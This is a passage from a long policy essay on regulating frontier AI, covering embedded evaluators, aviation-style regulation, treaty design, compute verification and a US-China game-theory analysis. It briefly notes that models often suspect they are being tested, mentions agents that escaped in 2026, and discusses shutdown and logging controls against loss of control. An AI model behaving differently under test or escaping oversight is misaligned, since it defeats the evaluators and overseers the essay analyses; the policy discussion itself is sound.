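A workable rule could set different requirements for different dangers. Testers can show that a model is able to help make a biological weapon, and the regulator can refuse to approve it on that evidence. Passing a test proves little about loss of control, so for that danger the regulator could require the company to restrict the model's internet access, record its actions and show that staff can shut it down quickly. Inspectors can check those precautions even if they can't tell what the model would do without them. But the precautions could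 fail against a sufficiently capable model. They can reduce the risk while better tests are developed, but they would not satisfy someone who thinks the next model could be catastrophic.

### Evaluators inside the companies

An inspector who sees only the finished model knows little about how the company made it. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes giving outside evaluators employee-like access. They could check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and study how it trains models as well as the finished product. According to ABC News, they would have offices, access badges and company laptops.

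Anthropic began giving METR this access in October. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that METR sent six people and that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as further evaluators. It also says that, to be independent, evaluators should hold no shares in the company they assess.

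The first results were mixed. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose whether they depended on anything Anthropic had removed. But Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and it heavily redacted METR's assessment of Anthropic's research pace. It had a legitimate concern about helping other developers move faster, and the report describes in general terms what is missing, but readers still have to take METR's judgment on trust. A public regulator could see everything and share the secret parts with a court or a legislative committee.

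Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not one, because it lacks independence, staff and any authority that Anthropic cannot take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have close social ties to AI company employees and that it shares a research center with some of them. Gyges argues that accountants with similar ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

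METR's defenders can point out that it is funded by donations and publishes the conflicts of interest it can't remove, though it does accept free access and computing from AI companies. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* says the group has never meant to claim that it audits companies or provides meaningful oversight. Gyges is right about METR's authority, but that is mostly a criticism of treating METR as a regulator. Six people with wide access can still discover things that no outsider would.

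Amodei compares the plan with banking, where government supervisors work inside the largest banks. Those supervisors have legal authority but still have trouble staying independent. In a 2009 review for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, the finance professor David Beim found that its supervisors deferred too much to the banks. Moving evaluators between companies every year or two would help, but they would lose some of the knowledge that makes them useful.

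Embedded evaluators also depend on employees who will talk to them. On October 9, OpenAI announced it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust." "OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks" (Associated Press, October 2026) reports that, according to the company, an investigation found they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job, and that he was told the problem was how he had communicated with it. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the firings had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out."

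The public evidence does not settle who is right. In both accounts, a private company decided what its staff could tell an outside evaluator and punished those it thought had broken the rules. Other employees may now tell evaluators less to avoid punishment. A law could solve this by listing what staff may always share with an approved evaluator and forbidding companies to punish them for sharing it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, includes embedded evaluators among five principles for legislation, so at least one company's chief executive supports making them compulsory.

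### How aviation built its regulator

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wants AI regulation to resemble that of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft. The history of aviation regulation gives some reason for hope. Congress passed the Air Commerce Act in May 1926, and the Commerce Department certified its first aircraft design within a year. But Congress did not create an independent aviation agency until 1958, two years after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing 128 people.

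The system has worked well for passengers. American airlines went almost 16 years without a major fatal crash, from February 2009 to January 2025. But certifying a new aircraft design usually takes five to nine years, while AI companies replace their best models within months. Jade Leung, the British institute's chief technology officer, worries most about how fast AI moves compared with governments, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). An AI regulator could investigate every serious accident, as happens in aviation, but it could not take years to certify each model.

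The FAA needs engineers who could earn more at the companies it regulates. Congress helped in 1996 by exempting the agency from most federal personnel rules, which let it design its own pay system. The FAA still hires many people from industry because few others understand aircraft well enough. It also authorizes manufacturers' employees to do much of the certification work on its behalf.

That arrangement failed with the Boeing 737 MAX. About 1,500 Boeing employees could act for the FAA, and the FAA office that oversaw them had roughly 45 people. Boeing had added software that could push the plane's nose down based on data from a single sensor. It made the software more powerful during development without telling everyone at the FAA who needed to know. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. Boeing later agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge of conspiring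 to defraud the agency. AI companies will always have more testers than their regulator, so the regulator would also be tempted to let them do the testing.

The FAA has also been too slow. GAMI, an Oklahoma company, spent about 12 years getting approval for an unleaded fuel for small planes, and the planes kept burning leaded fuel in the meantime. People blame an official who approves a product that causes a crash, but hardly anyone notices the harm from a delay. An agency can therefore trust a large manufacturer too much while being too cautious with a newcomer.

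### Entrenching large companies and the state

Opponents of an AI agency expect it to protect the largest developers. The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries generally acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. One reason for concern is that people move between public bodies and the companies. *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter from House of Commons committee chair Chi Onwurah, calls it "a clear conflict of interest" that the chair of Britain's research agency ARIA took a lobbying role with Anthropic while keeping his public post. ARIA funds research and doesn't regulate anyone, but a licensing agency would have the same problem with more at stake.

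An AI regulator should judge whether a model is dangerous, never whether the market needs another one. Aviation had a separate agency for market decisions, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which from 1938 decided which airlines could fly which routes and what they could charge. Over the next 40 years it admitted no new major airline. Congress ended most of these controls in 1978 and later abolished the board, but kept the safety rules.

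A cap on the pace of development makes that separation harder, because the regulator has to divide the permitted computing among companies. Basing each company's share on its present size would freeze today's ranking. The regulator could auction the shares instead, but the richest companies would probably buy most of them. An equal limit for every company would leave more room for newcomers, though the total would rise as more companies entered. Pre-release approval has the advantage of not requiring such rationing.

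Private evaluators could reduce both the government's power and its need for staff. Amodei suggests that the government could authorize and inspect them while keeping the power to block a release. But companies may choose the most lenient evaluator. Suppose five evaluators would each fail a risky model 70% of the time, independently. A company assigned one at random would pass 30% of the time, but a company that could try all five and needed only one pass would succeed 83% of the time (1 − 0.7⁵). The Decoder's *Dario Amodei’s new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that under Anthropic's legislative proposal, evaluators would be rated and assigned to companies to prevent this. Paying evaluators from a common fund would also stop a company from rewarding a favorable result.

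A regulator also needs money that neither the companies nor an unfriendly administration can easily take away. Fees could supply most of it. The US Food and Drug Administration charges more than $4 million to review a typical new drug application. At that rate, reviewing 24 models a year would bring in at least $96 million, almost ten times what Congress made available to CAISI. Small developers could pay less or nothing. The agency would depend on a steady flow of applications, so Congress should set the fees for several years at a time and require payment whether or not a model is approved.

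The fear of state power is harder to answer, especially in the United States. The Sanders–Casar bill would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence whose secretary the president could fire at will. A bipartisan board would be more independent, but only to the extent that the courts let Congress protect its members from dismissal. Amodei would limit the government's blocking power to hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research that makes those dangers worse, with safeguards against political favoritism. He runs a company that would benefit from predictable rules, but the narrow scope is still sensible. To punish a company for its chatbot's politics, a president would have to produce a false finding about one of those dangers and defend it in court.

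Some of these protections conflict. Automatic approval after a missed deadline would prevent an administration from blocking a model by doing nothing, but it would also let an administration that opposed regulation approve every model by cutting the agency's staff. Congress could instead let a judge grant a short extension when the regulator shows specific evidence of danger. An underfunded agency would still be unable to find that evidence, so Congress would also need to protect its budget.

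## Making, verifying and enforcing an international agreement

A national regulator can inspect only the companies its government has power over. If only the United States halted frontier development, Scher and colleagues estimate that a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China halted, a third country would probably catch up within a couple of years. These estimates are rough and date from 2025, but they show why people who want strict limits also want an international agreement.

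A secure American lead could make an agreement unnecessary for a while. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) accepts that export controls on chips and very strong protection of model weights might let the US government control frontier development through domestic law. But a six-month lead would not be long enough for a slowdown of several years.

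### How states bind themselves

Governments negotiate a text and then sign it, which usually shows only that they intend to join. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), a signatory doesn't have to carry out the treaty until it ratifies, but it should not defeat the treaty's purpose in the meantime. Most constitutions give the legislature a say in ratification. The treaty enters into force once it has the ratifications its text requires.

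A treaty can be prevented from taking effect if every state on a long list must ratify it first. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 needs ratification by 44 named states. Ratifications from nine of them, including the United States, China and Russia, are still missing, so the treaty is not in force 30 years later. The Montreal Protocol needed only 11 states, provided they accounted for two-thirds of the world's use of the chemicals it covered. An AI agreement could use a similar rule based on shares of the world's advanced chips, so that it could not take effect without the United States and China but no small state could block it.

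States can also leave an agreement. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) lets a member withdraw on three months' notice if "extraordinary events" threaten its supreme interests. At the speeds assumed earlier for H100 chips, a country with 100,000 of them could train a model using 1.2 × 10^26 operations in about five weeks, well within that notice period. An AI agreement would therefore need a longer notice period, with inspectors staying in the data centers until that period ended.

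In the United States, a treaty needs the approval of two-thirds of the senators present, or 67 if all 100 are there. President Barack Obama signed New START, which capped American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, in April 2010. The Senate approved it that December by 71 votes to 26, with 13 Republicans joining all 58 members of the Democratic caucus. To help win Republicans over, Obama had promised about $85 billion over ten years for the nuclear weapons complex. In 1999 the Senate had rejected the test ban treaty by 51 votes to 48, with only four Republicans in favor. Doubts about verification helped to defeat it, as opponents argued that other countries could hide small tests.

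With 56 Democrats in the Senate from January 2027, an AI treaty would need 11 Republican votes, two fewer than New START got. The Senate would need the same number to override a veto of a bill, but senators cannot make a president negotiate or sign a treaty, and he can decline to ratify one even after they approve it.

A president can avoid the Senate's two-thirds vote by making an executive agreement, either under the president's own constitutional powers or with Congress's approval. Congress can approve one by ordinary legislation, as it did in 1972 for an interim deal capping American and Soviet missile launchers. A 1961 law requires either a treaty or an act of Congress for any deal that limits American armaments in a militarily significant way, and senators would probably argue that the law covers limits on frontier models.

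Executive agreements bind the United States under international law, but they have a reputation for not lasting. Obama joined the Paris climate agreement without a Senate vote, Trump left it, Biden rejoined and Trump left again. Senate approval offers less protection than it seems to, because presidents have also withdrawn from treaties without asking the Senate, as George W. Bush did in 2002 with a treaty limiting missile defenses.

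Neither a treaty nor an executive agreement necessarily binds an AI company. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that even a ratified treaty is not automatically law that American courts can enforce. Either way, Congress would almost certainly have to pass a statute with penalties. The easiest American route may therefore be a single act that approves an executive agreement and imposes its limits on companies. If the president supported it, the act would need a majority in the House and 60 senators to end debate, rather than the 67 senators needed for a treaty.

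### Four levels of agreement

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's Dario Amodei set out several levels of agreement that governments could reach. ABC News describes the first three in order of difficulty. Amodei calls the most ambitious level a "worldwide pacing of the frontier" (quoted in The News International, *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?*, 2026).

| Level | What governments would agree to | What they would have to check |
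|---|---|---|
| Narrow bans | No use of AI for a few obviously dangerous purposes, such as making biological weapons | What laboratories, armies and customers do with models |
| Shared testing | Tests for cyber and biological risks before release, possibly through a global standards body | That the model tested is the model released |
| A speed limit | A cap on how fast AI systems can improve their successors | Research inside companies, including on unreleased models |
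| Full pacing | A worldwide limit on the pace of frontier development | Nearly all large-scale AI computing and research |

Governments would give up the least under the narrow bans, but these would still be hard to verify. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspections, and the Soviet Union joined it and then secretly built the largest biological weapons program in history. A ban on AI help with such weapons would still give governments a common reason to make their own companies block dangerous requests.

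Amodei argues that countries would give up "relatively little strategic advantage" under the speed limit by going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast." He compares it to Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers while leaving each side able to deter the other. Suppose the United States is six months ahead of China and both countries halve their speed. China would then need a year to reach today's American level, so the United States would not lose any of its lead.

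Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argue that China will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and that the United States must therefore be prepared to use "the threat of throttling" to encourage a mutual one. New START is a poor model for such a deal because it gave the United States and Russia the same ceiling. An equal ceiling on AI capability would let China catch up, whereas an equal speed limit would preserve the American lead. Negotiators would have to choose between them or offer China something else in return.

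Amodei supports pacing AI development but not stopping it. In his November essay he calls stopping "both infeasible and undesirable," partly because an authoritarian state might build advanced AI first. He also wants to keep export controls on China while seeking its cooperation. Scher and colleagues think a halt is the only acceptable policy. The two sides disagree mainly about whether developers can learn to control more capable systems while building them. Slowing down may give them enough time if they can, but would only postpone the disaster if they can't.

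### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft

In November 2025, the institute published the most detailed draft agreement for a halt. The United States and China would lead the agreement's council and could later admit other powers. Each would use its own inspectors and intelligence agencies to check compliance, so neither would have to trust a central body.

Governments would first have to find the chips that already exist. Scher and colleagues propose combining mandatory reporting with sales records, electricity data, intelligence work, whistleblowers and surprise inspections. They think voluntary registration would not be enough because each side would assume the other was hiding chips. Coalition members would also track every new chip from the factory. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about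 $500,000 in 2025.

At 40% of their peak speed, 16 H100s perform about 6.4 × 10^15 operations a second. They would take 18 days to reach the level that requires approval (10^22 operations) and about five years to reach the prohibited level (10^24). But ten such groups linked over the internet, using $5 million worth of chips, could reach 10^24 operations in about six months, or somewhat longer given slow connections. Each group would look legal on its own. The limit is low enough to leave a margin for this kind of cheating, since the resulting model would be well behind today's best. DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as much training compute.

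Limiting chips would not be enough for long, because training keeps getting more efficient. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind current language models, cut the operations needed for training by a factor of 7.2. If such progress continued, people could eventually train dangerous models on home computers, and Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could or should monitor those.

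They therefore want to prohibit research that aims at more capable general AI or would help people evade the agreement. Work on narrower systems such as self-driving cars could continue. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the prohibited work, so governments could monitor it through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence. Inspectors would also check that approved training runs used only listed methods. An unfamiliar algorithm would be a sign that somebody had been doing forbidden research.

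The ban on publishing new training methods is the hardest part of the draft to put into American law. In 1979 the government persuaded a judge to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about how hydrogen bombs work, but dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere. The ban would face the same constitutional challenge, and leaks would be at least as hard to stop.

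Countries outside the agreement would lose access to AI chips and the equipment for making them. If a country tried to build superintelligence anyway, members would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could escalate to other ways of disrupting the project. The restrictions would last until the danger had passed, which could take decades. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting them only after researchers had spent years reliably solving problems of alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) and experts agreed that the methods worked.

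### Getting there in stages

The draft acknowledges that governments lack the political will for the full agreement. It proposes a staged path that would start with transparency and confidence-building measures, add more demanding steps as support grew, and end with that agreement. Arms control has often developed this way. The incident hotline that the White House has moved to set up with China would fit an early stage.

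The Effective Altruism Forum post *the scramble getting in position to pace the frontier* distinguishes an interim deal from a durable one, and discusses how much the extra time would help with verification. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that it may be better to start with domestic rules and then expand them abroad. It argues that a domestic slowdown would affect China too, because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to draw on. Starting with domestic rules also has a practical advantage, since a government that already counts its own companies' chips has records to show foreign inspectors.

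Going slowly conflicts with another part of the institute's case. Scher and colleagues argue that governments must stop AI development before anyone trains a dangerous system or one that can substantially automate AI research, because afterwards they would have to control how people run models as well as how they train them. Anthropic now reports that AI leads about a quarter of its research, so that point may be near or already here. An agreement written in 2027 would probably need rules on running existing models, which Scher and colleagues expect to be more invasive than rules on training. Chips also keep spreading while governments build confidence in each other.

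### How inspectors could check

*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a University of Oxford report, argues that political support for an agreement can depend on whether each state can tell if the others are complying. Scher and Thiergart examined how governments could find AI chips, check that known chips are not being used for a large training run, and confirm that a model under test is the real one. Their estimates of how ready these methods are date from November 2024.

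| Method | What it could reveal or prevent | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Physical inspections and cameras | Chips missing from a declared data center | Usable immediately, if the host country gives access |
| Tracking chips from the factory | Smuggling and unregistered chips | Needs an early start; few companies to monitor |
| Location signals from the chip | A chip that has moved to another region | Needs chips that are harder to tamper with |
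| Re-running a sample of declared work | False records of what chips did | Needs a data center that both sides trust |
| Slow connections between groups of chips | Use of many groups in one training run | Needs minor changes to existing technology |
| A secure processor attached to each chip | Work that doesn't match the declaration | Under two years to design and test one version, then fitting it to chips |
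| Secure computing during tests | A different model substituted for the real one | Basic versions soon, but perhaps not safe from a hostile state |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Many kinds of violation, including secret research | Usable now |
| An AI inspector that both sides trust | Complex violations, without exposing secrets | Depends on further progress in AI |

Most of the verification methods Scher and Thiergart examined needed years of research before anyone could use them. They still thought governments could verify many agreements soon if they allowed enough access, because on-site inspectors can often substitute for technology that does not exist yet. But the methods that are ready are also the most intrusive. China would find a remote signal from a chip easier to accept than an American inspector in its data center, but the remote signal needs more work. In 2026, IFP, a Washington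 think tank, was still urging the United States to prepare verification measures with China and urging national AI institutes to develop the technical capacity together.

Scher and Thiergart would focus on tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centers. A hidden cluster of 160 H100 chips, enough to reach the draft agreement's prohibited level in six months, would use roughly as much electricity as a large supermarket, so a satellite would be unlikely to spot it. Few factories make the chips, so governments have a better chance of tracking them from the start.

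A chip could help verify an agreement by reporting its own location. A server sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a chip whose reply arrives within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,000 kilometers away. A cheater can delay the reply but cannot make it arrive faster than light allows. The weak point is the secret key that the chip uses to prove its identity, because somebody who extracted the key could move the chip and have another device answer in its place.

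Inspectors who know where the chips are must still find out how they are being used. A data center could log all its work, let inspectors re-run parts of it, and show that the unexplained computing time was too short for a prohibited training run. If the threshold for a prohibited run is low, this accounting must be very precise. In a year, 100,000 H100s running at 40% of peak speed perform about 1.3 × 10^27 operations. If inspectors could account for 99% of that, the remaining 1% would still be enough for a training run more than 12 times the prohibited size. They would have to account for more than 99.9% to rule out a prohibited run at that one site.

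Physical restrictions avoid some of this accounting. Chips training a model together must constantly exchange large amounts of data, but a chip answering a customer's question sends out only a little text. Inspectors could let 128 chips communicate quickly with each other but give the group only a very slow connection to the outside. The group could serve customers but would be nearly useless in a larger training run. Inspectors would need to see the cables but not the company's code, which makes this one of the more promising ideas for countries that want to protect their secrets.

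Checking test results is harder. Secure computing can show that the tested model is the one a company has deployed, but it can't improve the test, and current models often suspect they are being tested. Other agreements may be impossible to verify for political reasons. *Verification for International AI Governance* predicts severe political obstacles to detailed rules for AI in mobile devices such as weapons, since armies don't want foreigners inspecting their drones. Limits on large-scale training are among the easier ones to verify.

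### When cheating pays

An agreement can work without certain detection, as long as cheating is a bad bet. Let p be the probability that others catch a violation, L what the cheating state loses if they do, and G what it gains if they don't. The state complies if its expected loss is larger than its expected gain:

pL > (1 − p)G

The state complies when p, the chance of detection, exceeds G / (G + L). If G is 10 and L is 30, that threshold is 10/40, or 25%.

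The formula assumes that a state caught cheating loses its gain. It would if inspectors seized the chips halfway through training. But if they discovered a finished model and the state had hidden a copy, the state would suffer the penalty but keep the gain. The condition would then be pL > G, and p would have to exceed 33%.

The length of a secret project matters for the same reason. If inspectors have a 5% chance of noticing a project each month, they will catch a six-month project 26% of the time, which is just enough for compliance in the first example, but a three-month project only 14% of the time. As algorithms improve and training runs get shorter, the same inspections will be less of a deterrent.

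The gain from cheating, G, is the most uncertain number, and it depends on what leaders believe. A government that expected superintelligence to bring lasting military dominance might put G at 1,000. With L still at 30, inspectors would need to catch 97% of violations, which no known method could guarantee. But if the government thought a secret project would probably kill its own citizens, G would be negative and it would comply without inspectors. The institute's proposal relies heavily on leaders coming to believe that a secret project would be this dangerous. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that American and Chinese leaders did not believe this in 2025, and they expect political will to follow once leaders understand the danger.

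Credible penalties are also hard to arrange between superpowers. Sanctions on China or the United States would hurt the countries imposing them, so each side's main threat is to resume racing. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of violating a treaty on medium-range missiles. Years of complaints and sanctions did not bring Russia back into compliance, and the United States left the treaty in 2019. The threat to race works better if each side values the other's restraint. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) argues that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is constrained too. Wagman proposes shared warning signs and enforceable brakes, which would not require the two governments to trust each other.

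### What earlier agreements offer

Advocates of an AI agreement often point to older treaties. Three of the most successful differ widely in how they work.

| Agreement | Time taken | Inspection | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol (1987) | About two years from first talks to entry into force | National reports, plus independent measurements of the atmosphere | Trade bans against non-members; money to help poorer members comply |
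| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | About five years from the first full drafts | International inspectors check nuclear material in non-nuclear states | Referral to the UN Security Council |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | About 17 years from the start of committee work | Routine visits to declared sites, and surprise inspections on request | Loss of membership rights; referral to the UN |

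The Montreal Protocol is the best example of an agreement that got non-members to join. Its members could not trade the restricted chemicals with non-members, which made staying out expensive, and a fund paid developing countries' extra costs. Every UN member state has now ratified it. An AI agreement could also attract members by giving them chips and access to approved models, as Scher and colleagues suggest.

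Verifying limits on AI would be much harder than verifying the ban on ozone-depleting chemicals. In 2018 scientists found from air samples that emissions of a banned chemical were rising, and researchers later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after this became public. Secret AI training leaves no trace in the air. The restricted chemicals also gave no country a military advantage, and industry could sell replacements, whereas nobody has a harmless substitute for frontier AI that would be worth as much.

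Under the NPT, inspectors can track a measurable material. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats eight kilograms of plutonium as enough for a bomb, and aims to detect within about a month if that much goes missing in a form ready for weapons use. An AI agreement could define an equivalent amount of computing. For a limit of 10^24 operations, that would be about 160 H100 chips running for six months. Like nuclear material, chips are expensive and traceable, but a finished model is a file that someone can copy in minutes.

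The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) has helped keep the number of nuclear-armed states to nine, far fewer than many people feared in the 1960s, but it has had serious failures. Iraq, a member, ran a secret weapons program that inspectors missed until after the 1991 Gulf War. Governments responded by negotiating wider inspection rights. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. An AI agreement would differ most in who accepts the limits. The NPT let five countries keep their nuclear weapons while the others promised not to acquire any. A halt on AI would require the two leading countries to restrain themselves first, which is closer to disarmament.

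The Chemical Weapons Convention made powerful countries give up weapons they already had. The United States destroyed the last of the world's declared stockpiles in 2023. But by the time governments signed the convention, the strongest armies had better weapons, so they lost little by giving up chemical ones. Generals think they would lose more by giving up AI.

The Chemical Weapons Convention's surprise inspections are designed to protect trade secrets. A country can cover equipment, remove sensitive papers and switch off computers before inspectors enter. AI inspections would also need to protect trade secrets, but inspectors would need to see the computers. Violations would also be harder to identify than nerve agent in a chemical sample, because the same chips can train a forbidden model one day and answer customers the next. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*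 (Scher, 2025), which uses arms control treaties as models, acknowledges that benign AI activity is difficult to tell from dangerous activity.

Enforcement of the Chemical Weapons Convention was weak when a violator had a powerful ally. Syria joined in 2013, and investigators later found that its air force had used chemical weapons after joining. Members suspended some of Syria's rights in 2021, but Russia and China had already vetoed UN sanctions. An AI agreement that relied on the Security Council would have the same problem, because the United States and China can both veto its decisions. This is a good reason for the institute's draft to leave verification and enforcement largely to those two governments, though no one would then have authority over them.

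### Objections to a strict agreement

Scher and colleagues argue that a dangerous system would be hard to build in secret, because large training runs still need thousands of specialized chips and governments would use many detection methods at once, all of which a cheater would have to defeat. They are less confident about how well this would work over decades. They acknowledge that leaders who suspected a hidden project elsewhere might one day have to decide whether to abandon the agreement and build superintelligence themselves.

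The draft agreement keeps existing chips under guard, which its drafters admit would let a country start racing to develop AI quickly. If the chips and the factories that make them were destroyed, a cheater might need ten years or more to rebuild, but everyone would lose the use of today's AI. Keeping the chips seems a sensible compromise if the guards can respond within weeks. If a government expelled its inspectors and started training the same day, the other members would have about the length of the training run to respond.

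Civil libertarians have reason to worry about the monitoring of chips and, even more, of researchers. A government with a list of every capable AI scientist and the power to question them could easily abuse them. Scher and colleagues reply that governments already inspect nuclear facilities and restrict some nuclear research, and that narrow powers, transparency and oversight by several countries would reduce the danger. They also argue that the present course is worse for freedom, because superintelligence could leave between one and ten people in control of the most powerful technology in history.

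That comparison is convincing only if superintelligence is close and its owners can control it. Someone who doubts either point would have to accept a real loss of liberty to prevent a speculative one. The safeguards would also be weakest in the countries that need them most. Oversight by other countries might protect an American researcher, who could also go to court, but would do much less for a Chinese researcher whose own government ran the interviews.

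Using force against non-members is more troubling, because those countries would have broken no promise. The draft argues that force comes after diplomacy and sanctions, that countries have intervened before to stop the spread of weapons, and that a superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone. If the draft is right about the danger, its argument resembles a claim of self-defense. But international law does not give states a general right to attack a country because its research may become dangerous, and the experts who would have to judge the danger disagree about it.

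Force may not work either. Israel destroyed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Iraq then expanded its nuclear weapons effort in secret. After the United States and Israel bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran suspended cooperation with international inspectors. Bombing a data center would destroy chips but not copies of a model stored elsewhere. Against a nuclear-armed country, an attack could start the kind of catastrophe the agreement was meant to prevent. The draft would therefore most plausibly stop small states, which are also the least likely to build superintelligence.

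A temporary halt could become permanent. Scher and colleagues accept that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, but they want an agreement that can last for decades because nobody knows how long alignment research will take. The conditions they suggest for lifting the restrictions leave room for endless argument. Experts already disagree about whether today's methods work, and a country that was behind in AI, or comfortable with the restrictions, would have a reason to keep saying the evidence was inadequate.

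If an AI agreement had an expiry date, governments that wanted to keep the limits would have to defend them again after seeing how they worked. New START had a ten-year term and allowed a single extension of up to five years. The NPT began with a 25-year term, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. A known expiry date would also let companies and armies plan ahead, and they could spend the last few years of the agreement getting ready to race.

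## The United States and China

A global limit on frontier AI needs both the United States and China, because either could keep building frontier models after everyone else stopped. In 2026 the two governments held their first official talks on AI in more than two years. They set up a regular dialogue and agreed to warn each other about serious incidents, but neither has agreed to limit what its companies may train.

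### Their shares of computing and models

A 2025 survey of large AI computing clusters by the research group Epoch AI found that about 75% of their computing power was in the United States and 15% in China. The survey covered only a fraction of the world's AI chips, so these shares are rough. If they are about right, a treaty among all other countries would cover about a tenth of the computing power, and adding the United States would raise that to about 85%.

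Given these shares, a treaty that applied the Montreal Protocol's two-thirds rule to AI chips could take effect without China. Negotiators would have to set the threshold above 85% to make ratification by both the United States and China necessary, and at or below 90% to stop the rest of the world from blocking the treaty.

The American lead in computing probably continued in 2026. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned up to about $740 billion of capital spending for the year, Fortune reported in October. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, had a preliminary budget of about $23 billion, the Financial Times reported in December 2025. China also has trouble getting the best chips. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says the H200, a second-tier Nvidia chip, is still the most advanced one China can buy under license (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should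 involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Chinese companies have ordered few H200s while they develop their own chips, which Bessent thinks are "probably many years behind." He was defending the administration's export controls, so he had a reason to play down China's progress.

Chinese models are closer to American ones than the gap in computing suggests. Bloomberg Intelligence estimated in October that the best Chinese models trailed by about 3% on benchmark scores, down from 15% earlier in the year, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). The 3% figure probably understates the difference, because scores bunch together near the top of a test. A model that scores 94% is about 3% behind one that scores 97%, but it makes twice as many mistakes. Public benchmarks also leave out the models that companies keep for internal use.

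China could undermine a limit without matching the United States in AI. Its leading developers publish the weights of many of their models, so if China stayed out of a treaty, people in member countries could still download Chinese models.

### Two versions of the race

Suppose each government can either hold back or race. The table lists the American payoff first and the Chinese payoff second, and x is the payoff for racing while the other government holds back.

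| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 4, 4 | 0, x |
| United States races | x, 0 | 2, 2 |

If x is 5, each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. It gets 5 instead of 4 if the other holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if the other races. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both race and get 2, although each would get 4 if both held back. Trust alone can't solve it, because a government that is certain its rival will hold back still gains by racing.

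If x is 3, racing alone is worse than mutual restraint. Game theorists call this kind of game a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but only a hare alone. Let q be the chance that the other side holds back. Holding back is worth 4q on average, and racing is worth 3q + 2(1 − q), or q + 2. Holding back is better when 4q > q + 2, or when q is more than two-thirds. A government that is 60% sure its rival will hold back should therefore still race, but should hold back if it is 70% sure.

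Inspections can turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. Suppose x is 5, but the other country has a two-thirds chance of discovering a secret project early enough to race as well, leaving both with 2. Cheating is then worth 5 × 1/3 + 2 × 2/3 = 3 on average. Sabotage could have a similar effect. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that rivals would disable any project that came close to giving one country dominance, for example with cyberattacks.

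The two governments may also disagree about x. If Washington thinks x is 5 and Beijing thinks it is 3, the United States will race whatever China does. China, expecting this, will race too, because a payoff of 2 is better than 0. Restraint by both is therefore ruled out if even one government believes in a decisive victory.

Trump talks as though racing alone would benefit the United States most. He has said that whoever wins superintelligence wins, and Bessent calls the American lead the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers already use. The best evidence for this view is that AI has become much better at finding software flaws, so the leading country might exploit them faster than others could fix them. But nobody has shown that such an advantage would last, or that it would let one nuclear power disarm another.

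Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that the situation is closer to a stag hunt. They say an AI system powerful enough to win decisively would also be hard for the winner to control, and building it might provoke the losing side to attack before it was finished. The escaped agents of 2026 and the British institute's warning that no known method ensures good behavior support the point about control but don't prove it, since the winner might use its lead to make its systems safer.

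It is harder to tell what Chinese leaders believe. Xi Jinping says AI must develop under human control, while Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that it could threaten humanity, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). Scholars at Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, who do not speak for the Chinese government, warn that governments could mistake AI-enabled cyber incidents for deliberate escalation, and that neither China nor the United States gains if small groups can use AI to make biological weapons.

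China's main AI policy, the "AI Plus" plan of August 2025, is mostly about using AI throughout the economy, though some Chinese companies openly aim for superintelligence. If Beijing doesn't expect superintelligence soon, it may see a cap as giving up real growth to avoid a speculative danger.

### The talks of 2026

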